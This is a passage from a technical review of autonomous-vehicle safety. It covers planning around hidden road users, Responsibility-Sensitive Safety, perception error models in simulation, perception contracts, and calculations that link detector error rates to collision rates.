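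Orzechowski and colleagues tested this at three simulated junctions, with a desired speed of 9 m/s (32 km/h). At a T-junction, a container hid the main road until the car was about 2 metres from joining it. The researchers had doubled the container's size to exaggerate the problem. A planner that ignored hidden traffic did not slow down for the first 2.1 seconds. It then detected a vehicle and braked as hard as it could, but too late to avoid a crash unless the other driver reacted. The planner that used reachable sets stopped in time. With no vehicle on the main road, it slowed to about 2.4 m/s (9 km/h) and could then see far enough to join safely.

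Koschi and Althoff ran their prediction software in a BMW during four drives along a 17-kilometre route on public roads near Munich. Over 29,818 planning steps, the software predicted the movements of 163,715 detected road users and 211,863 imaginary ones. A planning cycle took about 10 milliseconds on average, and a collision-free path existed in all but a few situations.

These drives are good evidence that the calculation is fast enough, but weak evidence about occlusion, because the software assumed a fixed, unobstructed rectangular view around the car. It therefore did not allow for pedestrians hidden behind a parked van, for example. Koschi and Althoff also calculated the car's paths after the drives, because they did not yet have official approval for the planner to control the car on these roads.

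*Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent planner that uses the reachable sets of imaginary vehicles to set a speed limit that changes as the car approaches a junction. The planner plans two paths at once, one for continuing and one for falling back. Zheng and colleagues tested it in simulation and in real-world experiments at junctions with blocked views.

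### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The guarantee holds only if road users stay within the assumed limits. Koschi and Althoff assumed that pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s. During their drives, the software had to raise this limit for 5.83% of the detected pedestrians, to an average of 3.4 m/s and a maximum of 6.8 m/s. Across all types of limit, measurement errors and gaps in the map caused most of the violations, but some road users did exceed the limits. The software cannot raise the limit for a pedestrian who is still hidden behind the van, because it has no measurements of that pedestrian.

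Setting every limit at the physical extreme would avoid this problem, but the car could then hardly move. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, base more moderate limits on the legal duty of care, which requires drivers to take reasonable precautions. They worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. Their model, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), is meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in one, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from hitting it.

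RSS turns five rules into mathematics: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. The first rule requires a minimum distance between a rear car travelling at v_r and a front car travelling at v_f:

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v_r + a_acc·ρ)² / (2·b_rear) − v_f² / (2·b_front)

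Here ρ is the rear car's response time, and a_acc is its maximum possible acceleration during that time. It then brakes at b_rear or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than b_front. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, with a response time of 0.3 seconds, possible acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 7 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front one. The minimum distance is then about 7 metres, or about 19 metres if the front car is stationary. With a stationary front car and no acceleration, the formula becomes the sight-distance rule, so driving by sight distance amounts to assuming that a stopped car is just out of view.

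The proof that the rear car never hits the front one works the same way as the escape paths. When the gap shrinks to the minimum, the rear car must respond and brake until the gap is safe again, and the minimum is defined to leave enough room for this. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a proof for movement along the lane, checked with KeYmaera X, a program for verifying proofs about moving systems.

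Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off in choosing the numbers. If b_front is too low, a front car that brakes harder than assumed can cause a crash the proof does not cover. If it is infinite, the rear car must treat every car ahead as stationary, and traffic cannot flow normally. They therefore want regulators to help set the values.

### Reasonably foreseeable behaviour

IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, addresses part of this problem by listing the minimum assumptions that developers must consider about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) uses the example of whether a human driver would expect a pedestrian near the road to jump sideways into the traffic at any moment.

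The hidden pedestrian is harder to allow for. The slides *Metrics and Assumptions in Safety Assurance* (2020) use her top speed as an example of what industry and government need to agree on. With a 2-metre gap beside the van, the car can drive at 35 km/h if she is assumed to move no faster than 2 m/s, but at only 10 km/h if the assumed maximum is 4 m/s. Somebody has to decide whether a running child is reasonably foreseeable, as is surely the case on a street with a school.

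Data can inform that decision. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) applied the standard's method to driving data to derive limits on how other road users move. IEEE's working group for the standard says that a companion document, published as IEEE 3321, covers how developers can choose and validate such values. But driving data describes people the sensors could detect, and people who step out from behind vans may behave differently.

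### The cost in speed

The main objection to worst-case planning is that it makes a car crawl or stop. *Don't double it* (2026) describes early methods that assumed an infinitely long vehicle could emerge from a hidden area at maximum speed. It warns that such assumptions can cause deadlock in dense traffic and create danger by making the car's behaviour unpredictable. In a narrow street with parked cars a metre from the car's path, the 10 km/h limit that allows for a walking pedestrian would apply along the whole street.

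The few measurements available are for single manoeuvres, so they do not show how much time a car would lose on a whole journey through a city. In the T-junction test, the car slowed from 9 to 2.4 m/s. If it slowed and sped up again at a comfortable 2 m/s², it would lose about 2.4 seconds. This overstates the loss, because the comparison speed of 9 m/s made no allowance for the turn, which any driver would slow down for.

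Some of the slowdown is necessary to drive safely at a blind junction. Another of the simulated junctions, where a building hid the crossing traffic, has traffic lights in reality, evidently because road designers had also decided that drivers could not rely on seeing each other there.

A planner can recover some of the rest by remembering what it has seen. In the third test, a passing vehicle hid a lane that had just been partly visible, and the planner slowed down as if it had never seen the lane. Suppose the car saw 40 metres of empty lane one second ago. A vehicle entering at 15 m/s could have covered only 15 metres since then, so the nearest 25 metres must still be empty. *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking* uses this kind of reasoning to rule out some possible hidden vehicles, so the car can drive more efficiently and keep the guarantee.

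A planner can also slow down earlier and more gently. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026), the planner builds a tree of possible speed profiles for the next five seconds. It keeps a branch only if the car would avoid all visible road users, assuming they move as predicted, and could still stop safely if a hidden vehicle appeared. The planner calculates how the view will change along each branch, so it can prepare for a hill crest before it shortens the view.

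Nyberg and colleagues simulated a car approaching such a crest, with a desired speed of 54 km/h and a view that shrank from 50 metres to 15. They compared three versions of the planner:

| Planner | Behaviour at the crest |
|---|---|
| Ignores hidden vehicles | Keeps its speed and cannot stop for a stationary vehicle beyond the crest |
| Adds a safety check against hidden vehicles | Brakes hard after two seconds even if the road is clear, then speeds up until the check intervenes again |
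| Plans ahead for the shorter view | Slows down early, needs no emergency braking and can stop in time |

The last version avoids needless emergency braking by planning ahead, but it still has to slow down somewhat. The sight-distance formula gives a maximum speed of about 41 km/h for a view of 15 metres, with the simulated car's braking of 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 seconds.

### Weighing the chance that someone is there

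A *probabilistic planner* allows some risk if a hidden person is unlikely enough. For example, slowing from 50 to 40 km/h for 50 metres past a van adds 0.9 seconds to a trip. If someone steps out at the critical moment on one pass in 100,000, slowing down every time adds 25 hours of travel for each collision it prevents. If the rate is one in 1,000, as it might be outside a school, it adds 15 minutes. A planner that uses these probabilities could drive faster on an empty industrial road and slower near the school, while a worst-case planner treats a van the same way in both places.

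The probability is hard to estimate. Some methods calculate it from traffic and road conditions. *I Know You Can't See Me* (2021) describes one by McGill and colleagues that accounts for cross traffic, sensor errors and how attentive drivers are. Recent learned methods, according to *Don't double it*, divide a hidden area into a grid and predict the probability that each cell is occupied. They could in principle learn to anticipate hazards the way a cyclist does when slowing down beside parked cars in case a door opens. Like any learned model, they could also fail under distribution shift, for example by giving too low a probability in a city where people cross the road more often than in the training data.

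Planners can miss rare events even when their probabilities are correct. Many of these planners treat driving as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, in which the car chooses actions based on the probabilities of things it cannot observe. The exact calculation is usually too slow, so the software samples possible futures. Nyberg and colleagues point out that sampling handles rare events poorly. If someone steps out in one future in 100,000, a sample of 1,000 futures will miss that event 99% of the time.

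*I Know You Can't See Me* notes that probabilistic planners cannot guarantee safety. Orzechowski and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by keeping the worst-case guarantee everywhere and using predictions to choose how comfortable the evasive manoeuvre should be. At a junction where conflict is unlikely, the car would approach faster and brake harder if somebody did appear. Where conflict is likely, it would slow down early.

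### Moving to see more

A car can also move sideways to see farther around an obstacle. Suppose a person stands just beyond a parked van, 1 metre past its far end and half a metre in from the side facing the traffic. If the camera passes 2 metres from the side of the van, it first sees her when it is 4 metres short of the van's far end. If it passes 3 metres away, it first sees her at 6 metres. Moving over by a metre therefore reveals her from 50% farther away, measured from the van's far end, and gives her farther to walk before she reaches the car's path. However, it also brings the car closer to oncoming traffic.

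A planner uses *active sensing* when it chooses movements partly for the view they will give. At a blind junction, this means creeping forward until the side road becomes visible, as the car did behind the container. The planner by Nyberg and colleagues takes future views into account but adjusts only speed, though they say it could be extended to steering.

*Game-theoretic* methods allow for the possibility that a hidden driver may not be able to see the car either. They treat road users as players who each choose the best action given what they expect the others to do. In a *hypergame*, players can have different ideas of the game they are in. For example, when a truck blocks the view between a turning car and an oncoming one, each driver may believe the road is clear. A planner that expected the other driver to give way would be wrong, because that driver does not know the car is there.

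*I Know You Can't See Me* uses hypergames to test planners for this kind of mistake, not to drive the car. Game theory used for planning has a weakness similar to that of probabilities, because its predictions depend on how well the model captures other people's choices. For example, a model that assumes people choose their best action does not describe a hidden child chasing a ball.

### When the car misses someone in plain view

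All of the worst-case guarantees assume that the car correctly detects everything in its visible region. Orzechowski et al. and Nyberg et al. state this assumption explicitly. Koschi and Althoff build it into their definition of the field of view as the area where the car is guaranteed to detect every other road user.

No detector described so far meets that definition. Even the one that Onyenweaku and colleagues tested on KITTI missed some pedestrians in full view. A pedestrian the detector misses in the middle of the road can be in more danger than one hidden behind a van, because the planner places imaginary road users only at the edges of the view and treats the space between them as empty.

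Nyberg and colleagues suggest shrinking the assumed field of view by a small margin, so that the planner treats the strip at the edge as hidden. This could help with someone who is half visible at the corner of a van, but not with a person the detector misses in the middle of the view, unless the margin is so large that the car can hardly move.

A stricter test of what counts as visible would help more. Orzechowski and colleagues describe building the visible region directly from range measurements. If the planner counted an area as empty only when lidar rays had passed through it, the area behind a solid object would stay unknown even if the detector failed to recognise the object. That unknown area would be a reason to slow down, although sparse measurements could still miss someone small or far away.

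The guarantees also assume that the map is accurate and that other drivers obey traffic law. The method discards lanes where traffic has to give way, so it does not account for a hidden driver who runs a stop sign. IEEE 2846 does not cover perception errors, so a car can satisfy every assumption in the standard and still hit someone it failed to detect.

### Sharing sensor data between vehicles

If another vehicle can see behind the van, it can send the car information about what is there. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) estimated how much this would help in *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation*. They used recorded traffic from junctions in four Chinese cities and from the Waymo Open Dataset of American roads.

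Their measure, *Risk of Tracking Loss*, takes account of both how dangerous a hidden road user is and how long the blockage lasts. At each moment when something blocks the view between two road users, their risk is:

P = k·Δv/d², up to a maximum of 1

Here Δv is their relative speed, d the distance between them, and k a weight that is larger if their paths are likely to cross. Adding up P over an unbroken period of occlusion gives a risk in seconds. For example, if P stays at 0.1 for two seconds, the risk is 0.2 seconds, or 200 milliseconds. Each road user's score is the highest risk from any such period with any other road user. Wang and colleagues call a score below 50 milliseconds low and one above 200 milliseconds high.

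The score is not a probability of collision, so halving it may not halve the number of crashes. The researchers also tuned the weights themselves. The paper is inconsistent about which of the two road users must see the other for the risk to be zero.

They then simulated traffic in which some vehicles shared what they detected. The table gives the average score of the worst-affected 10% as a fraction of its value without sharing. The last row is a simple calculation for comparison.

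| Share of vehicles connected | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changchun, between vehicles | 92% | 82% | 64% | 42% | 1% |
| Tianjin, vehicles with pedestrians and riders | 91% | 75% | 46% | 20% | 0% |
| Merging lane, between vehicles | 88% | 72% | 51% | 34% | 25% |
| If one sender and one receiver must both be connected | 94% | 75% | 44% | 19% | 0% |

The benefit comes late in adoption because both the sending and receiving vehicles must be connected. If half of all vehicles are connected, the chance that both vehicles in a given pair are connected is only a quarter. The Tianjin results are close to this calculation. Results were worse in Changchun, where Wang and colleagues attribute the slow improvement to dense traffic with frequent occlusion. On the merging lane, a quarter of the risk remained even with every vehicle connected, because some vehicles were hidden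 from all the others.

Cheaper receivers could reduce risk before most vehicles are fully connected. Wang and colleagues also simulated a system in which vehicles without full equipment could still receive warnings. With 25% of vehicles fully connected, this system reduced risk more than the ordinary system did with 75%. Raising the share above 50% brought little further improvement.

In the simulations, messages arrived instantly and a vehicle detected everyone in its line of sight within 75 metres. In practice, a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres during a delay of a tenth of a second, and the sending vehicle's detector will miss some people. A planner can safely use a message that someone is behind the van, since a false report would only delay the car. Relying on a message that nobody is there is riskier, because the car would speed up when the other vehicle's detector may have missed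 someone.

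## Simulation experiments: which perception errors lead to collisions

Planners can guarantee safety only if the car detects everyone in view, which no detector does. To find out which errors cause collisions, researchers add perception errors to driving simulations and record what the car does. The most consistent result is that missing an object for a long time does more harm than detecting it on and off. However, the experiments vary in quality, and there is little evidence on how closely their results match real driving.

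### Perception error models

A simulator can generate artificial camera images and lidar points and feed them to a real detector, but this takes a lot of computing power. A *perception error model* replaces both the sensors and the detector. The simulator already knows the true position of every object, so the model takes this true list, deletes some objects, shifts others, and passes the altered list to the planner. *CoPEM* (2022) describes a procedure for each object:

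1. Find the condition that applies to it, such as "directly ahead and close".
2. Use the detection model for that condition to decide whether the object goes on the list.
3. If it does, draw random errors for its position and other properties, and add them to the true values.

The planner then responds to the altered list, the simulated car moves, and the process repeats. A miss that delays braking therefore changes the car's position in the next frame.

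### Fitting a model to a real detector

Developers get the error rates for each condition separately, by running a real detector on labelled recordings and comparing its output with the labels. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* divides the area around the car into zones, based on distance and on which sensors cover them, and allows separate models for day and night. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) developed a general fitting procedure and tested it with Apollo, an open-source driving program, and the nuScenes dataset. Their model also has separate error rates for each level of occlusion.

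The model must also allow for what happened in the previous frame. Suppose developers want to model how a detector misses partly hidden cars 30 to 50 metres away. They go through 10,000 pairs of consecutive frames and get these (invented) counts:

| | Detected in next frame | Missed in next frame |
|---|---|---|
| Detected in this frame | 7,800 | 200 |
| Missed in this frame | 200 | 1,800 |

The detector loses a car it has just detected 2.5% of the time (200 / 8,000) and finds a car it has just missed 10% of the time (200 / 2,000). A model that uses these two probabilities, called a *two-state Markov chain*, misses cars in 20% of frames, and its miss episodes last 1/0.1 = 10 frames on average, or one second at ten frames per second.

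In a simpler model, the detector would miss each car in 20% of frames at random, and the average miss episode would last only 1.25 frames. In the example by Salay and colleagues, it takes 14 missed frames in a row to cause a crash. About 25% of miss episodes last that long with the Markov chain (0.9¹³), compared with fewer than one in a billion with random misses (0.2¹³). A simulation with random misses would make this detector look almost perfectly safe.

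A detector tends to keep missing unusual cars, and even the Markov chain may underestimate this, because it gives a missed car the same 10% chance of being found in every frame, however long the detector has been missing it. Piazzoni and colleagues used *hidden Markov models*, a more flexible type with unobserved states. One of these states could stand for "hard to recognise", which would make long runs of misses more likely.

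Each extra condition also splits the data into smaller groups. Five distance ranges, three levels of occlusion, day or night, and dry or wet weather make 60 combinations. Heavily occluded people on a wet night may appear in only a few recordings, so the error rates for them will be very uncertain.

The pattern of misses can matter even when there is no risk of collision. *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* (2025) tested software that controls traffic lights based on which vehicles self-driving cars detect. One simulation removed vehicles from the detections at random and another did so realistically, with similar numbers detected on average. The random misses affected the software less because they were brief and scattered. With realistic misses, a car driving behind a truck kept missing the vehicles ahead, so the software underestimated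 the delay there.

### How long an error lasts

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* experimented with hand-chosen errors, which let the researchers vary one property at a time. Apollo drove a simulated car that followed another vehicle to a red light, at average speeds of 7, 10 or 15 m/s. The researchers varied how often the vehicle ahead was on the object list and how long it stayed missing from the list, and ran each combination at least 30 times.

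Collisions became rarer as the share of frames with a detection rose to about 75%, but not beyond that. The length of the gaps between detections mattered more. The car could avoid a collision even when it failed to detect the other vehicle in many frames, as long as each gap was short.

In one test, a pedestrian crossed the road in front of the car. Random errors in the car's estimate of her position, with standard deviations of up to 12% in distance and 1.5 degrees in direction, did not noticeably reduce safety. In another test, the pedestrian stood in the middle of the road, and the car failed even when it had her exact position. This was a weakness in the planner, so the test could not show how much perception errors mattered.

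A car can also fail to brake for a pedestrian whom its detector finds in every frame. In a further test, the tracker sometimes lost its record of the crossing pedestrian and treated her as a new object. As the chance of this approached 50%, the software could no longer estimate her speed, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path and did not brake. Frequent short interruptions had been fairly harmless when the car was following another vehicle, because that vehicle was already in its path. For a pedestrian about to enter the path, the planner also needs an estimate of her motion.

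### Adding errors at a junction

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) compared six types of error in 18,356 simulations of a junction without traffic lights. The car had to find a gap between five crossing vehicles, which had right of way and reached speeds of up to 54 km/h. In 8,695 baseline runs, it had only ordinary sensor noise. In the other 9,661 runs, the software added one type of error with a given probability. The researchers chose the errors by hand instead of fitting them to a detector. The errors included vehicles that did not exist, which some perception error models cannot produce because they only alter real objects.

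The study reports *odds ratios*. The odds of a collision are the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without, and the odds ratio is these odds divided by the baseline odds.

| Error | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One crossing vehicle is missing | 5.20 | 3.91–6.88 |
| All vehicles in a sector 40–60° wide are missing | 4.92 | 3.69–6.54 |
| Positions are rotated by 5–25° | 2.52 | 1.94–3.27 |
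| A vehicle is reported that does not exist | 2.23 | 1.53–3.17 |
| Information arrives 0.29 or 0.58 seconds late | 1.81 | 1.11–2.81 |
| All distances are wrong by the same proportion | 1.46 | 0.68–2.74 |

The regression results imply that a little over 1% of baseline runs ended in a collision, so an odds ratio of 5 means that about 6% of runs did. Missing vehicles and blind sectors were clearly the most dangerous errors, but their intervals overlap too much to show which was worse. The effect of wrong distances was not statistically significant.

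This ranking depends on the layout of the junction. Rotating all positions 25 degrees to the right raised the odds of a collision sevenfold, but rotating them to the left had no significant effect. The odds also depended on which vehicle the error affected. Removing or inventing the first crossing vehicle raised them sixfold, while doing the same with the third lowered them to about a quarter of the baseline. Nascimento and colleagues expect that different starting speeds or positions would change this result.

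The odds of a collision also depended on how likely the error was to occur:

| Probability of the error | 1% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio | 0.64 | 1.00 | 2.36 | 3.47 | 8.53 |

The results for 1% and 5% did not differ significantly from the baseline, but this does not mean that a detector with a 5% miss rate is safe. In half of the set-ups, the software determined at the start of each run whether the error would be present for the whole run. With a probability of 1%, only about ten of nearly 1,000 such runs contained an error. In the other half, the software determined this again in every computing cycle, about every 14.5 milliseconds, so at 1% most errors ended almost immediately. Neither arrangement resembles a detector that misses one particular car for two seconds.

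Errors that lasted for the whole run had an odds ratio of 3.86, compared with 2.34 for intermittent errors. These ratios understate the difference, because only about 18% of the runs in the first group contained an error, averaged over the five probabilities. If the other runs in that group had collisions as often as the baseline, roughly 20% of runs with a lasting error ended in a collision. For intermittent errors, the figure was about 3%.

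However, the baseline runs seem to have differed from the others in some way besides having no errors, which makes comparisons with the baseline, including the odds ratios, less certain. Nascimento and colleagues also measured how close the car came to the nearest vehicle. This distance averaged 8.62 metres in the baseline and 6.89 metres in the set-ups with lasting errors. But about 82% of the runs in those set-ups contained no error. If these error-free runs had matched the baseline, the average would have been at least 7.05 metres (0.82 × 8.62, before rounding), even if the distance in every other run was zero.

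### A vehicle that disappears and returns

Even a short gap in detection can cause a crash on a highway. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) simulated a car with automatic emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. With no perception errors, the car followed another vehicle on a highway without colliding. When the vehicle ahead disappeared from the car's list of detected objects for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision.

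These collisions happened after the vehicle had returned to the list. The controller treated it as a new object and started assessing the danger from scratch, so the car braked an average of 0.6 seconds later than it should have. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 17 metres in that time. One remedy would be to store the missing vehicle's last position and speed and use them when it reappears on the list.

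The researchers tested another remedy, slowing down whenever detections became unstable. This reduced the collision rate from 27.3% to 9.4% and made trips 6.8% longer.

False alarms needed a different solution. A vehicle that did not exist caused emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs, and in most of these cases it was on the list of detected objects for less than 0.3 seconds. When the car waited for an object to appear in three consecutive frames before braking, needless emergency braking fell by 63.7%. But at ten frames per second, the same rule delays braking for real objects by 0.2 seconds, which matters most when a real vehicle has just reappeared.

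These percentages are only a rough guide, because the paper does not identify the simulator or the detector, or give the number of runs with errors. It is also inconsistent about the error-free runs. Emergency braking was supposed to start when a collision was less than 1.2 seconds away, and the paper reports that it started in 6.1% of those runs, but also that the time to a collision never fell below 1.6 seconds. The explanation for the late braking is more useful than the exact collision rate, because developers can check whether their own controller has this flaw.

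### Training a detector to avoid the costliest errors

If some misses are much more dangerous than others, developers can train a detector to avoid the dangerous ones in particular. A simple way to identify these is by location. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), for example, counts a missed car as hazardous only if it is inside a defined region of interest.

Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, calculated the danger of each miss for a small aircraft that uses a camera to detect other aircraft and climbs or descends to avoid them. For each situation, they compared the risk of a collision if the detector misses the other aircraft now with the risk if it detects it. Both figures assume that the detector then goes on making errors at its usual rate. Here is an example with invented numbers:

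| Time left to avoid a collision | Risk if missed | Risk if detected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty | 3% | 2% | 1 point |
| Just enough | 60% | 5% | 55 points |
| Too little | 99% | 98% | 1 point |

A missed detection matters little when the aircraft has plenty of time to avoid a collision, because the detector will get more chances. It also matters little when the aircraft no longer has time to get out of the way. Training should therefore concentrate on situations where the aircraft has just enough time to do so.

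Corso and colleagues did this in two ways. They generated more training images of the situations where the difference was large, and they changed the *loss function*, the score that training tries to minimise, by adding a penalty for risk:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × risk

Here λ sets how much the risk counts. The researchers then simulated 1,000 encounters in which the two aircraft would have come within 100 metres horizontally and 50 metres vertically if neither had reacted. The detector trained with both changes had 37% fewer of these near-collisions than one trained in the ordinary way. Changing only the training images reduced them by 33%, while changing only the loss function helped slightly. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing better training examples, which developers can do without changing the training method.

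The loss function made a bigger difference in a simpler test, in which software balanced a pendulum using camera images. Software trained with this loss function kept the pendulum up for an average of 492 out of 500 time steps, compared with 234 for ordinary training. The direction of an error matters a lot here. If the software estimates that a tilted pendulum is upright, it does nothing and the pendulum falls, but if it overestimates the tilt, it still pushes the right way.

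The aircraft result has several limits. The simulated aircraft flew in straight lines, and the risk calculation left out false alarms, on the grounds that they make a flight less efficient but do not cause collisions. In busy airspace, however, a false alarm could make the aircraft climb needlessly and bring it closer to a third aircraft. The method also assumes that perception has no memory of earlier frames, so it would need changes to work with a tracker. Corso and colleagues say that the method does not guarantee safety.

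### Perception contracts

A *perception contract* is a way of proving that a system is safe even though its perception is inaccurate. It sets a limit on the errors and has two conditions:

- *Conformance*: in all the situations the contract covers, the perception component's estimate stays within the limit.
- *Correctness*: the controller keeps the car safe whenever the estimate is within the limit.

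For example, a contract might require the estimate to be between 26 and 36 metres when the vehicle ahead is 30 metres away. The controller must be safe even if it acts on an estimate of 36 metres. If both conditions always hold, a car that starts in a safe state will stay in one.

While driving, the car has only the estimate, not the true distance. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) therefore invert the contract to find which true states could have produced the estimate. If an estimate of 30 metres could mean any true distance from 25 to 34 metres, the car acts as if the vehicle ahead is 25 metres away, because that is the riskiest possibility. Miao and colleagues trained a neural network to predict this range on about 5,000 estimates, each paired with the true state.

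The experiments tested the method in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on a car that had to stay in its lane behind another vehicle. The 54 scenarios combined three road shapes, six types of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With real detectors for vehicles and lanes, it hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane in 45 scenarios, all in conditions chosen to be difficult, such as heavy fog and rain. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe, and the car took only 2.8% longer on average to complete them.

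In the other 12, the contract was broken because the true state was sometimes outside the predicted range. Even the riskiest state in the range could then be less dangerous than the true one. The car can't detect this because it has no access to the true state. In a separate check on new data, the range contained the true state 91.2% of the time. At ten estimates per second, the remaining 8.8% would amount to nearly one violation every second. The proof of safety requires that there be no violations, though many may be harmless.

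A contract also can't easily allow for a vehicle that the detector misses completely. If an empty road and a missed vehicle both produce an empty object list, then to be safe, the car would have to respond to every empty list by driving as if there were a vehicle ahead, at any distance where the detector might miss one.

### How closely simulation matches the road

The collision rate in a simulation depends on both the detector and the controller. Miao and colleagues tested three controllers with the same detectors in the same weather. Nine of the 12 failures involved one controller, while another was safe in all 15 of the difficult scenarios it faced. Developers who change the planner therefore cannot assume that an earlier result still applies.

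The result also depends on whether simulated errors occur together as they do on the road. Fog can make a detector miss several people at once. An error model that simulates each miss independently would produce such cases far too rarely, unless it has separate error rates for fog. Recordings of ordinary driving also contain few moments just before a crash, so a model fitted to them must extrapolate the error rates for the situations that matter most.

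Simulating the sensors as well can produce images that differ greatly from real ones. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared them using a similarity score, where 1 means identical. Images from a pure simulation scored 0.21, while images from a mixed set-up with real and simulated parts scored 0.93. Perception error models avoid this mismatch if developers fit them to recordings from real sensors.

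Direct comparisons of simulated and real outcomes are scarce. Vassilev and colleagues argue that their two drives past a partly hidden stop sign confirm that their simulations are accurate. The same kinds of failure occurred in the drives as in the simulations, so they are not just a product of the simulator. However, two drives are too few to show whether these failures are as common on real roads as in simulation.

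In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) chose test cases in simulation and repeated them on a track with a real self-driving car. They found that simulation was effective at identifying cases worth testing on the track, and that they could systematically measure the gap between simulation and the track. This supports using simulation to search for dangerous situations, but using it to predict how often a car will crash requires much stronger evidence that simulated and real failure rates agree. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* gives an example of how to reason formally about that agreement, but presents it as only a first step.

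## Reliability calculations: from perception error rate to collision rate

Simulations can show which errors cause collisions, but not how many collisions to expect in a million hours on real roads. Engineers estimate that number by multiplying how often perception fails by the share of driving situations in which a failure would cause a collision, with each measured separately. This assumes that the two are independent, which is often wrong. A parked van can both cause the failure and create the danger, and it can block the view of every sensor on the car at once.

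### Misses that matter

Oboril and colleagues, who worked at Intel and Mobileye, use this formula:

collision rate = perception error rate × probability of being in a dangerous situation

A situation counts as dangerous here if a perception error in it would cause a collision. For example, a car pulling away usually doesn't create a dangerous situation, because missing it would do no harm.

They applied the formula to cars following one another on German motorways, using 150 hours of drone video from the highD dataset. A car was in danger if the vehicle ahead was braking, or if the car was faster and could reach that vehicle within five seconds.

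| Speed | Share of driving time | Share of that time in danger | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% | 7.2% |
| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% | 11.3% |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% | 1.4% |
| Total | 100% | | 19.9% |

About one severe miss in five would therefore lead to a collision. A miss is "severe" if it could cause a crash with serious or fatal injuries, which Oboril and colleagues take to mean a speed difference of more than 30 km/h. The paper's results use a factor of 0.199, although at one point it gives the factor as 0.176, which is the figure for the middle speed range alone.

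Developers can also run the calculation backwards to get an *error budget*, the highest error rate that still meets a safety target. If the target is one severe collision per million hours, the budget is 1/0.199, or about 5 severe misses per million hours. Human drivers on German motorways have a severe accident about once in 130,000 hours, according to the same paper. A car would match that rate with one severe miss about every 26,000 hours.

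Perception cannot use the whole budget, because other parts of the car fail too. Berk and colleagues calculate the car's dangerous error rate by adding the rates for perception, planning, and the brakes and steering. If perception gets half of the budget, it is allowed 2.5 severe misses per million hours.

The motorway calculation leaves out false alarms. In the recorded traffic, a phantom object would have had to cause emergency braking for more than a second to have noticeable consequences. At 130 km/h, even one second of needless braking leads to a severe crash only if the car behind is less than 20 metres away. A budget for city traffic might need to include false alarms.

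The factor of 0.199 is probably too high. It implies that cars on a motorway spend a fifth of their time in situations where a miss would cause a collision. But a driver who is slowly catching up with a lorry and looks away for half a second rarely hits it.

### A demonstration with one lidar detector

Oboril and colleagues then calculated a collision rate from a measured error rate. They tested PointPillars, a neural network that detects objects in lidar data, on 1.4 hours of recordings published by the ride-hailing company Lyft. The network had three severe miss episodes, which lasted 17 frames in total.

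| What counts as one error | Severe misses per hour | Hours between collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Each missed frame | 12.1 | 0.4 |
| Each miss episode | 2.1 | 2.3 |

The first row uses the paper's own method, although the paper prints the rate as 12.1 errors per second instead of per hour. The second row applies the same factor to episodes.

These figures demonstrate the method and do not measure any product's performance. PointPillars is an academic detector that found about 90% of objects, and it worked without cameras or radar. The recordings did not come from motorways, because no public motorway dataset was large enough. The recordings also lacked detailed speeds, so the researchers assumed that every missed vehicle was standing still and that the car was driving at the speed limit. They then multiplied by danger probabilities from motorway traffic, where the vehicle ahead is usually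 moving, and this probably overstates the risk.

Three episodes are also too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the episode rate is 0.4 to 6.3 per hour, which corresponds to one collision every 0.8 to 11 hours.

Neither way of counting is quite right. Counting frames treats a one-second gap in these recordings as five separate chances of a collision, while counting episodes gives a one-frame gap the same weight as a ten-second gap. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge the problem and plan to include duration in a later version.

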